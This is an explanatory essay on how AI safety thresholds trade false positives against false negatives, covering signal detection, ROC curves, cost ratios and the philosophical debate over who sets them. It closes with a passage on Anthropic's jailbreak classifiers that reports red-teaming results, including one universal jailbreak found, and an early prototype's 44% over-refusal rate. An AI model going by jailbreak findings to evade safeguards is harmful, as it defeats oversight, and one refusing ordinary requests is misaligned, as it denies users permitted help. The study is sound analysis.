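# Who chooses the balance between false positives and false negatives in AI safety thresholds

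## How a threshold trades false positives against false negatives

In AI safety, a threshold is the cutoff at which a score, a test result or a judgement triggers a safety action. Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, set many of them. A filter blocks a user's request once its danger score passes a set value. A company adds stronger safeguards once a new model does well enough on tests of dangerous skills. Engineers halt a training run, or an AI agent working on its own, once its behaviour looks bad enough. Staff call the police about a user once a conversation looks threatening enough. Legislators also set thresholds when they define in law which AI incidents a company has to report.

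Each of these cutoffs can produce two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a safety action taken when there was no danger, as when the filter blocks a biology student's homework question. A false negative is a danger that triggers no action, as when the filter lets through a request from somebody trying to grow a pathogen. No cutoff eliminates both, because the scores of dangerous and harmless cases overlap. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this point about airline security. However accurate the algorithm, some harmless passengers will score higher than some dangerous ones, so officials need a cutoff before they can put anyone on a no-fly list.

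Lowering the cutoff catches more threats but also stops more harmless people. Whoever picks the cutoff therefore decides, knowingly or not, how many false positives are as bad as one false negative. This number is called the cost ratio. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists and engineers should be allowed to set it themselves.

### Counting the errors

The arithmetic comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote its early papers on ideal signal detectors at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021), and psychologists soon applied the theory to human hearing and sight. Diagnostic medicine adopted the same tools in the 1970s and 1980s, and they are now standard in machine learning (Wixted, *Signal Detection Theory*, 2026).

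In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, is then 1 in 100,000. The company runs a filter over the requests and picks a cutoff at which it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones. The filter's recall, the share of truly dangerous cases that it catches, is 95%. At the same cutoff it also blocks one harmless request in a thousand, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that trigger the action, is 0.1%. Since nearly 10 million requests are harmless, the filter blocks about 10,000 of them. Its precision, the share of triggered actions that were warranted, is therefore 95 out of 10,095, or just under 1%.

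Precision falls sharply when the danger is rare, even if the detector is good. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) describe a detector of plastic explosives that the US aviation regulator once considered for luggage. It had a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. They cite an estimate that, in ordinary airport use, it would have raised 5 million false alarms for every real bomb.

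### The ROC curve

Moving a filter's cutoff changes both its recall and its false positive rate. Engineers plot this as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, recall on the vertical axis, and one point for each cutoff. A filter that blocks nothing is at the bottom left corner, one that blocks everything is at the top right, and one that guesses at random falls on the diagonal between them. A useful filter's curve lies above the diagonal, rising steeply at first and then more gently. The highest scores belong mostly to dangerous cases, so the first few blocks raise recall a lot. Dangerous cases are rarer at lower scores, so each further gain in recall means blocking more harmless cases.

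Swets and colleagues illustrate the bend in the curve with mammograms. Suppose doctors call a woman back for more tests when her probability of cancer is above 5%, and that this finds 80 of every 100 cancers but also calls back 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the doctors lower the cutoff to 2%, they find 95 of every 100 cancers but call back 50 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff moves them along the test's curve without changing how well the test distinguishes women with cancer from healthy women.

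Moving the threshold is different from improving the curve, but simple scores tend to conflate them. Wixted compares two people who take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% and wrongly claims to know 50%. The first person, who is more cautious, gets 84% of the answers right overall, and the second gets 74%. Yet on the standard model their memories separate old faces from new ones equally well, and the whole gap comes from how readily each of them says "old".

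Better evidence raises the entire curve, but someone still has to decide whether to use the improvement to reduce false negatives or false positives. In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read mammograms with the help of a checklist and a statistical estimate of the probability of cancer. Among 1,000 patients of whom 32% had cancer, the improvement was enough either to find 42 more cancers with no more false alarms or to avoid 82 false alarms while finding the same number of cancers. A safety team that builds a better filter must likewise choose between catching more attacks and bothering fewer users.

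### When acting is worth it

To find the best cutoff, start with a single case. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, count the cost of one false positive as 1, and let R be the cost ratio, so that one false negative costs R. Acting is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so the expected cost of acting is 1 − p. Holding back is a mistake only if the case is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × R. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

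p > 1 / (1 + R)

| Cost ratio R | Act when the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

It can be rational to act against someone who is probably innocent. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Similarly, if letting a harmful request through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a filter should block a request that has a 98% chance of being harmless.

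The rule also works in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would agree to a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is in effect treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold's implied cost ratio is the ratio that would make that threshold the best one, whether or not anyone has stated it.

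The rule needs real probabilities, and a filter's raw score often isn't one. Requests that score 0.9 may be harmful only one time in a thousand. The rule also needs to weigh each error by how much better the outcome would have been with the right decision. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, point out that if a disease has no treatment, missing it may do little harm, however terrible the disease. Similarly, a filter does little harm when it misses a request for facts that are in every textbook.

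Someone who sets a threshold without weighing the two errors against each other still ends up with a ratio. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, counts both errors equally and so sets R at 1. In the invented example, a company would be right about 99.999% of requests with its filter off and about 99.9% with it on, so by this measure the filter makes things worse. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, find it hard to imagine any field in which the two errors are equally harmful. Yet accuracy is still widely used. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, one of which was FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

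### Reading the cost ratio off a chosen cutoff

Outsiders rarely know the probability at which a filter acts. They are more likely to know its error rates, and the ROC curve turns those into a cost ratio. Let b be the base rate. If a company lowers the cutoff a little, recall rises by some amount and the false positive rate rises by another. Per request, the gain is b × R × (rise in recall), and the loss is (1 − b) × (rise in false positive rate). The company should keep lowering the cutoff as long as the gain is larger, and stop where the two are equal. At that point

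slope of the ROC curve = ((1 − b) / b) / R

where the slope is the rise in recall divided by the rise in the false positive rate. Peterson, Birdsall and a colleague named Fox derived a general form of this condition in 1954. Solved for R, it becomes the tool for reading values out of a threshold, which Kaivanto and Steel call reverse engineering:

implied R = ((1 − b) / b) / slope

Back to the invented chatbot. Its engineers are considering a lower cutoff, with a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

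| Setting | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful caught | Extra harmless blocked per extra harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Higher cutoff | 95 | about 10,000 | about 105 | about 105 |
| Lower cutoff | 97 | about 50,000 | about 515 | about 20,000 |

The lower cutoff catches two more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is at least about 20,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The formula gives the same result. Recall rises by 0.02 while the false positive rate rises by 0.004, so the slope is 5, and dividing the 99,999 harmless requests per harmful one by 5 gives about 20,000.

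The average at the lower cutoff, 515 harmless blocks per catch, obscures this almost completely. It spreads the 40,000 new blocks over all 97 catches, although the higher cutoff already made 95 of those catches with 10,000 blocks. The average is the right figure for deciding whether to have the filter at all, but the choice of cutoff should depend only on how many harmless blocks are added for each additional catch. A company that defends a very low cutoff by its average understates the number of harmless blocks for each of the last two catches by a factor of about forty.

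The method usually gives a range. If the company stays at the higher cutoff, it has judged the filter better than no filter, which implies a ratio of at least 105, and it has rejected the move to 97% recall, which implies a ratio of at most about 20,000. Measuring more cutoffs would narrow this wide range. If the engineers had also tested a cutoff with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.02%, moving from there to 95% would have added about 1,600 harmless blocks per extra catch, and the bottom of the range would rise to 1,600. An outsider can infer almost nothing about the ratio from a published false positive rate alone. Estimating it requires the base rate and both error rates, at the chosen cutoff and at its neighbours.

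Some people who set thresholds avoid weighing the two errors against each other by capping the rate of one and minimising the other. They decide, for instance, that the false positive rate must not exceed 0.1%, and accept whatever recall that allows. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion. It is convenient, and it may be sensible where people can agree on a limit more easily than on the relative weight of the errors. But the limit still fixes a point on the curve, and the slope at that point implies a relative weight. That weight will change whenever the base rate or the filter changes, even if the limit stays the same.

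### Where the method gives out

A single ratio is right only if all misses are equally bad and all false alarms are equally bad, and neither is true of most real filters. In Elkan's card example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment, so the right cutoff for a ten-dollar purchase is far from the right one for a ten-thousand-dollar purchase. The difference in harm is even larger between missing a request about nerve agents and missing one about shoplifting. The people who bear the false alarms also differ in how they weigh them against misses. Vickers and colleagues think reasonable men might ask for a biopsy at anything from a 10% to a 40% risk of cancer, which means treating a missed cancer as anywhere from 9 times to 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

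False alarms can also do more harm as they accumulate, because people stop responding to them. Swets and colleagues report that US aviation officials have asked whether pilots will still react quickly if only one cockpit alarm in 20 is real. The regulator once ordered airlines to shut off their collision-warning devices because they badly distracted pilots and controllers. Buyers of such systems commonly specified a high recall and did not mention false alarms.

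The base rate is a bigger problem. Kaivanto and Steel take a published estimate that a missed case of tuberculosis is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and apply it with the same moderately informative test in different places. With the low base rate they use for the United States, the best cutoff falsely flags 1.6% of healthy people. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the disease was about 17 times as common, the best cutoff falsely flags 78%, even though the two errors are weighed the same way. Anyone who uses a cutoff to infer how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm will be wrong by about a factor of ten if their base rate is wrong by a factor of ten. If 1,000 of the invented requests had been harmful instead of 100, the step to the lower cutoff would have implied a ratio of 2,000. Base rates for AI misuse are hard to estimate because, unlike a pathologist who can eventually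 establish whether a tumour was malignant, a company often never learns what a user meant to do with an answer, especially when its filter flagged nothing.

People who want harmful answers rephrase their requests to get past filters, a problem radiologists don't face with tumours. Google, in its guidance for developers, describes attempts to get around content rules as a frequent target of input filters. Once attackers find a wording that scores below the cutoff, the filter's previously measured recall no longer holds. The harm from one miss may also grow, since others can reuse a wording that works. The trade-off curve still describes how the filter performs on the test set, but how well it describes the filter in use depends on how hard people are trying to evade it.

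Finally, the chooser may never have had a ratio in mind. Scientists in many fields treat a result as significant when chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, largely because journals expect it. Kaivanto and Steel work out which values would justify that cutoff. When a test discriminates well and false hypotheses outnumber true ones by ten to one, the 5% rule suits somebody who thinks a missed discovery is nearly three times as bad as a false one. If false hypotheses outnumber true ones by only two to one, it suits somebody who thinks a false discovery is almost twice as bad as a missed one. Few researchers hold either view. Kaivanto and Steel note that these values would justify the cutoff for somebody who accepted them, but need not be anyone's motive for using it.

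An implied cost ratio is weak evidence about intentions but better evidence about consequences, and it gives critics something definite to ask about. Swets and colleagues found that each manufacturer of HIV blood tests had picked its own cutoff, with US regulators' approval, and that nobody seemed to have published a reason. One test caught 95% of infections with a false positive rate of 17%, while another caught 92% with a rate of 5%. The makers had chosen these cutoffs for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. The cutoffs did not change when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, so a false diagnosis was given the same weight as a wasted pint, whether or not the makers intended this.

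### Thresholds written in words

Many safety thresholds are rules stated in words rather than cutoffs on a numerical score. A company may tell its staff to contact the police when a threat is "credible and imminent". Threats vary in credibility and imminence, and the phrase marks the point at which staff should act. Each added condition raises the cutoff. Staff who report only threats that are both credible and imminent will make fewer needless reports than staff who report any credible threat, but they will miss more of the people who plan to attack in three months. The criminal trial is a familiar example of a threshold stated in words. Wixted treats it as an ordinary detection task in which the court must answer yes or no from noisy evidence.

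When a threshold is defined in words, the people applying it decide exactly where the cutoff falls, and their decisions differ a good deal. To qualify for US disability benefits, applicants have to show, among other things, that their impairment is "severe". Swets and colleagues report that about two-thirds of rejected applicants who appealed won. Some of that may be because people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal, but Swets and colleagues interpret it as a large shift in the effective threshold from one level of review to the next.

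In a US Air Force study from the 1970s, researchers took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians which ones had cracks. Among the 121 technicians who used ultrasound, false positive rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%, even though everyone examined the same specimens. Some technicians were better than others, but they also had no shared standard for how much evidence they needed to report a crack.

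An outsider can still estimate the ratio behind a worded standard, but only roughly. The number of reports staff made and the number that proved warranted give the precision, but they don't cover cases just below the threshold. To assess those, the company would have to record the people its staff considered reporting but didn't, and find out what happened to them.

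## Whether scientists and engineers may set the cost of error

The makers of HIV tests picked their own cutoffs, and each Air Force technician decided alone how much evidence was enough to call something a crack. Since the late 1940s, philosophers of science have argued about whether the people who produce evidence should also decide how bad each kind of error would be. On the traditional view, scientists should find out what is true and leave questions of value to others. The main challenge to this view is the argument from inductive risk, a term the philosopher Carl Hempel introduced in the 1960s for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

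### The argument, step by step

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its most explicit early form:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
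4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner compares two hypotheses from quality control, one that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and the other that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would want to be surer of the first. The decision rule in the previous section expresses the same idea numerically. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever thought about the question in those terms.

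Defenders of value-free science already had an answer to older arguments. They agreed, for example, that values influence which problems scientists study, but said that this choice comes before the science starts. Rudner's argument is harder to answer because accepting a result is part of the science. He worried that scientists who weighed the harm of an error by intuition rather than consciously left part of their method out of control, and he wanted them to state their value judgements openly. Critics have mostly attacked the first and third steps of his argument, and hardly anyone disputes the second.

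### Three readings of the same rat livers

Rudner wrote about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the same problem comes up much earlier, whenever scientists choose a method, classify their data or adopt a background assumption. Her main case is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with it, and regulators relied heavily on the results to set limits. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and in 1990 for the paper industry, without repeating the experiment. The table gives the number of rats diagnosed with liver tumours in each reading.

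| Daily dose, nanograms per kilogram | Dow, 1978 | EPA, 1980 | Paper industry, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses. But at 10 nanograms, the tumour rate exceeded that of the undosed rats by 35 percentage points in the EPA's reading and by only 16 in the paper industry's. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

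These differences don't show that the sponsors swayed the pathologists. Toxicologists had revised the categories for liver abnormalities in the mid-1980s, which may explain part of the drop, and Dow's own reading found more tumours than the paper industry's. But even with the new categories, the seven pathologists of 1990 disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Douglas's argument holds even if all of them were honest, because a pathologist needs some policy for borderline slides. Calling them all harmless produces few false positives but misses some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer and leads to looser limits. Calling them all cancerous does the reverse, so industry may pay to meet limits that are stricter than necessary.

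Hiding which rats had been dosed could not spread the errors evenly across dosed and undosed animals, as it normally would. The higher doses visibly damaged the liver, so pathologists could recognise the slides from those rats, which included most of the borderline cases.

The scientists then had to interpret the counts. Rats given the lowest dose had no more tumours than undosed rats. That could mean small doses are safe, or that 50 rats are too few to reveal a rise of one case in a hundred. A larger study would have helped, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose set limits about 100 times as high as those in countries that assumed there was none, such as the United States.

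Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist asks for, but never to serve as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless, for example, is no reason to believe that it is. She also exempts research in which a mistake would affect nobody outside the field, such as work on the properties of atom beams.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's first step, arguing that scientists should work out how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. Whether the batch is safe enough depends on whether it is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify which. If the laboratory accepts the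 hypothesis on everyone's behalf, it will apply the wrong standard for either the doctor or the vet. The problem is worse for a scientific law, because people will rely on it in countless decisions with different stakes. Jeffrey did not think his position fully satisfactory, but many philosophers still treat it as the most serious reply to Rudner.

Rudner had tried to answer Jeffrey's argument in advance. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, so the same problem arises again. This is the weaker of the two answers, because the regress may do little harm. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, point out that in a well-run study statisticians can put fairly tight bounds on the uncertainty due to chance, and can stop there.

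The better answer is that scientists can't calculate a probability without first accepting certain data and assumptions. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, traces this argument through several philosophers. Daniel Steel argues that every probability depends on data, background knowledge and a statistical model that somebody has already accepted. Eric Winsberg argues similarly about climate models, although Wendy Parker thinks he exaggerates how much social values affect the estimates. In the dioxin case, any probability that a given dose causes cancer depends on how the pathologists classified the slides. An official who receives only the final figure can't correct for an undisclosed policy on borderline slides. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but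 still concludes that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements when they communicate their results.

Both sides have a point when the scientist is testing an AI model. A company might ask an evaluator whether its new model could seriously help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the evaluator might report a probability of 10% instead of a verdict. The company could offer the model on its own website behind filters, or it could publish the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone could run it without filters and nobody could recall it. Suppose the company thinks that missing a real danger would be 4 times as bad as a false alarm under the first plan and 99 times as bad under the second. It should then withhold the model from the website if the probability is above 20%, and withhold the weights if it is above 1%. At 10%, it can offer the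 model on its website but should not publish the weights. A single verdict of "dangerous" or "safe" would have been wrong for one of the plans, just as a single verdict on the vaccine in Jeffrey's example would have been wrong for the doctor or the vet.

But the evaluator had to make judgement calls to reach 10%. They had to decide how to grade answers that were half right, and whether to count a refusal as inability or as an obstacle that a determined user would get around. Suppose that the strictest reasonable grading gives 4% and the most generous gives 25%, and that the website would be acceptable at 4% but not at 25%. An evaluator who reports only 10% has then largely made the decision for the company. It would be better to report all three figures with the grading rule behind each. The company could then choose for itself, at least on the judgement calls that the evaluator noticed,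 though there will be others and no report can list them all. An evaluator can therefore achieve Jeffrey's division of labour in part, and comes closer to it by disclosing more.

Nobody can weigh each probability separately for a filter that handles millions of requests a day. The nearest equivalent is for engineers to measure the ROC curve and let somebody else choose a point on it. But the engineers would still have decided which test requests to label as harmful, and some of those requests will be as debatable as the rat livers.

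### Error costs inside the model

In machine learning, values can influence a model before anyone chooses a cutoff. Karaca gives the example of a bank that wants software to sort loan applicants into good and bad risks. During training, the software adjusts its settings to minimize its total error on past cases, so somebody has to specify how much each kind of error adds to the total. A bank that is keen to lend will give more weight to turning away a reliable customer, while a cautious bank will give more weight to lending to an unreliable one. The same data will then produce different models. Giving both errors equal weight is also a choice, as it is when engineers judge a filter by its accuracy.

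Karaca argues that engineers should get these costs from the model's intended users, based on how much risk those users can bear. Karaca also thinks Douglas finds social values in too many steps of the process. In Karaca's view, checking a finished model's predictions against the correct answers in a test set involves no social values, though deciding whether the match is good enough does. This is right for loans, where the bank eventually learns who repaid. It is less convincing for harmful requests, because the "correct answers" are labels that people assigned. Karaca's account also gives only the model's users a say in the balance between errors. The user of loan software is the bank, so an applicant it wrongly turns away has no say in the cost assigned to that error.

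The people affected have even more at stake in criminal justice. The philosopher Justin Biddle has studied software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Sterkenburg's summary in *Values in Machine Learning*, Biddle thinks its developers make value-laden choices about, among other things, how to frame the problem, which data to use, what counts as fair, what form the output takes and how much to disclose. One such system, COMPAS, drew criticism because its rates of false positives and false negatives differed between groups of defendants. Later work found that people with the same score reoffended about equally often whichever group they belonged to, which is also a kind of fairness. Except in trivial cases, no system can be fair in both ways at once. A cost ratio alone doesn't settle which kind of fairness to choose, because it specifies how many false alarms are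 worth one miss but not how those false alarms should be distributed between groups.

Sterkenburg himself argues against a broader claim, which the philosophers Gabbrielle Johnson and Ravit Dotan have defended in different forms. Any set of training data is compatible with many models, so something besides the data has to select one. Johnson and Dotan argue that this ultimately brings in social or other non-scientific values. Sterkenburg thinks that doesn't follow, because the selection can rest on a factual belief about the task. When Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they based its design on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere too. Whether that assumption about images is true doesn't depend on anyone's values.

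Sterkenburg finds choices that the facts leave open, such as using a measure of error that is convenient to compute. Sterkenburg doesn't assess the argument from inductive risk, but identifies a natural place to apply it, which is the decision that a trained model is good enough to use. Setting a safety threshold involves that decision. The case for treating it as a value judgement rests on the harm that errors do, and doesn't depend on the claim that values shape everything in machine learning.

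### Whether values weaken the evidence

Uygun Tunç and Tunç dispute the third step of the argument, that the standard of evidence should depend on how bad a mistake would be. They deny that scientific standards would be arbitrary without social values. Particle physicists demand far stronger evidence than psychologists because they work with different sample sizes and a different proportion of true hypotheses, not because a false discovery in physics would hurt more people. Within a field, researchers with opposite politics use the same cutoff, which lets them compare and combine results. Uygun Tunç and Tunç grant that scientists have to balance making discoveries against avoiding mistakes, but they regard both as scientific goals.

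They also fear that if values may move the standard of evidence, nothing limits how far. Researchers can find support for anything if the rules are loose enough, and dismiss any finding they dislike if the rules are strict enough. In 2011 one team deliberately used loose rules to produce evidence that listening to a Beatles song made people younger. Douglas forbids scientists to count their wishes as evidence, but they could get the same result by adjusting how much evidence they require. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also describe a darts player who hits the bullseye six times out of ten, then defines a sharpshooter as someone who does exactly that, and changes the definition in every bar. A company that decided what counts as a dangerous test score after seeing its model's results would be doing much the same.

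As a remedy, Uygun Tunç and Tunç propose separating the question of whether the evidence supports a claim from the question of whether to act on it. Officials can reasonably act on weak evidence when waiting might be disastrous, without any scientist having to call the evidence strong. Uygun Tunç and Tunç thereby concede most of what matters for AI safety, because a safety threshold triggers an action and so belongs to the second question, where they accept that values have a place.

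The objection has more force against evaluators. An evaluator who thinks a missed danger would be catastrophic may be tempted to grade a model's doubtful answers as successes. Suppose this multiplies every reported probability by 2.5, and the company, unaware of it, holds back whenever the reported figure exceeds 20%. The company is then holding back whenever the uninflated figure exceeds 8%. That treats a miss as more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm, although the company meant to treat it as 4 times as bad. Nobody chose the higher ratio or can see that it is being applied. The evaluator should grade as accurately as possible and leave the caution to whoever sets the threshold. Borderline answers still need a rule, and the best protection is to fix and publish it before the test. That doesn't determine which rule to pick, so it only partly solves Douglas's problem.

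### Who else could choose

Much of this debate concerns the individual scientist, but the person who applies a threshold often had no part in setting it. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, gives the example of a hospital technician who follows the laboratory's standard procedure for blood tests without knowing the trade-offs behind it. Those trade-offs may reflect the values of an institution or of experts who retired long ago. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for old trade-offs that persist in instruments and conventions, sometimes exposing people to risks they would reject if someone explained them. One example is diagnosing patients with cutoffs meant for screening donated blood. The choice of threshold is therefore partly political, and several parties besides the scientist could make it.

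The case for letting experts weigh the errors is that they understand what the errors look like and what tends to follow from them. Some choices can only be made by the person grading a slide or an answer, because nobody else knows there was a choice. Douglas also argues that scientists are as responsible as other people for harm they could have foreseen. The strongest objection is that knowing how pathogens spread doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many students it is acceptable to block to prevent one attack.

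Experts also have interests of their own. Magnus discusses Barry Marshall, who swallowed bacteria in the 1980s to show that they could make a healthy person ill, as part of his case that they cause stomach ulcers. Marshall's research funding was running out, and Magnus thinks this helps explain why he gave more weight than his colleagues did to the chance of being right. Magnus doesn't consider that irresponsible, and Marshall was risking his own health, whereas an AI evaluator whose next contract depends on the company being tested puts other people's safety at risk.

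If courts made the company pay for the harm caused by its false negatives, it would have a reason to take both errors seriously, since false positives already lose it customers. It also has the best data and can change a cutoff within hours. But liability covers only part of the harm. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so beyond that point, further deaths cost it nothing. Victims may never be able to prove that a chatbot's answer contributed. When a filter wrongly blocks a medical researcher, the company loses at most a subscription, while patients may lose a treatment. A firm that minimises its own costs could therefore be too lax about rare disasters and too strict about small harms that make embarrassing headlines. It may also fail to weigh the costs it does bear. Magnus imagines an engineer who cuts corners to meet a product deadline, creating risks that don't reflect anyone's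 values, including the company's.

A third possibility is to let the people exposed to the harm decide. This works well in medicine, where a man considering a biopsy risks both a missed cancer and a needless procedure and can choose his own ratio, but it works badly when different people bear the two errors. Almost everyone is exposed to an engineered pandemic, including people who have never used a chatbot, while biologists and their patients bear most of the harm from blocking biology questions, so each group would favour the ratio that suits it. Nor can each person have a separate threshold, since a pathogen released because of one user's request would spread to people who had chosen a stricter one. Somebody therefore has to combine people's preferences, which individual consent cannot do.

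Combining people's preferences is a legislature's job, and a regulator can do it with delegated powers. Both answer, directly or indirectly, to the people harmed by misses and the people harmed by false alarms. They can require companies to disclose error rates and can hold them all to one standard, so that a careful firm doesn't lose customers to a careless one. The usual objection is that they are too slow, because a law can take years, while a filter may need a new cutoff the day after somebody publishes a way around it.

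Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by fixing the cost ratio instead of the cutoff. Engineers would then recalculate the cutoff whenever the filter or the base rate changed, without a change in the law. But politicians would have to state publicly how many researchers they would block to avoid missing one attack, and few would want to. The regulator would also depend on the company for the figures, and might just approve the cutoff each company picked, as US officials did with the HIV tests.

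A deliberative public body, such as a citizens' assembly, might find it easier to name a number. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear from experts and those affected, discuss the question for several days and make a recommendation. Magnus notes that Douglas's later work discusses ways to inform scientific decisions by combining expert analysis with public deliberation. Assembly members have no shares in the company, no election to win and more time than most voters to think about the trade-off. Their main weakness is that they can judge only what the organisers show them. Whoever writes the briefing can tilt the result by describing the missed attacks vividly and the blocked research as a statistic. In AI safety, some of the most important evidence, such as how a model helped with a pathogen, may be too dangerous to show them. They would then have to rely on a summary from the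 same experts or companies whose judgement they were supposed to replace.

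## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and the refusal rate they were tuned to

Anthropic's own researchers chose the cutoffs for the refusal classifiers that stop Claude, the company's AI model, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These classifiers are separate automated systems that read requests or answers and block those they score as harmful. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse requests for help with these weapons, but people can get around that training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer anyway. Here a false positive is a harmless conversation that the classifiers cut off, and a false negative is an answer that gives real help with a weapon and reaches the user. Anthropic has published enough to show how it picked the cutoffs, but not enough to work out how many false positives it considers as bad as one false negative.

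### From a written list to a cutoff

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first version of its jailbreak classifiers. Anthropic started with a plain-English list of forbidden and allowed content, called a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids, for example, help with producing the most tightly controlled chemicals or getting around export controls. It allows questions about soap, fireworks, medicines and school laboratory work. Questions about crimes that don't involve chemistry, such as making a fake ID, are also allowed, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content.

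A version of Claude without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category on the list. The researchers translated and rephrased these to add variety, mixed in harmless text from contractors, and used the result to train two smaller language models. One scores the user's request. The other reads the answer as Claude writes it and keeps updating its estimate of how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If either score passes its cutoff, the user gets no further answer.

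The list of allowed content mattered for safety as well as convenience. Training on examples from it improved resistance to jailbreaks by over 40%. A classifier that can't tell a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe needs a high cutoff to avoid blocking lessons, which makes it miss more recipes.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cutoffs for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks in a test set while staying within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations and could not exceed 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, refusals could rise by at most 5 percentage points. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which caps one type of error and minimises the other. The researchers don't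 explain why they chose these three limits.

### The published figures

An early prototype of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers shows the effect of focusing almost entirely on false negatives. It refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one, and nobody succeeded.

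The next version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the public announcement, describes a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% of them succeeded, and with the classifiers, 4.4% did. The prompts all aimed at the same ten questions, so they varied mainly in how they asked. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. In a public demonstration the same month, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts to break the system, and one entrant found a universal jailbreak.

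*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, which covers all four kinds of weapon. The researchers measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They did this in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the classifiers score real conversations without interrupting them. They also paid people to attack the system (red-teaming). In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as working on a question only if the answer had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table compares this system with three earlier ones.

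| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
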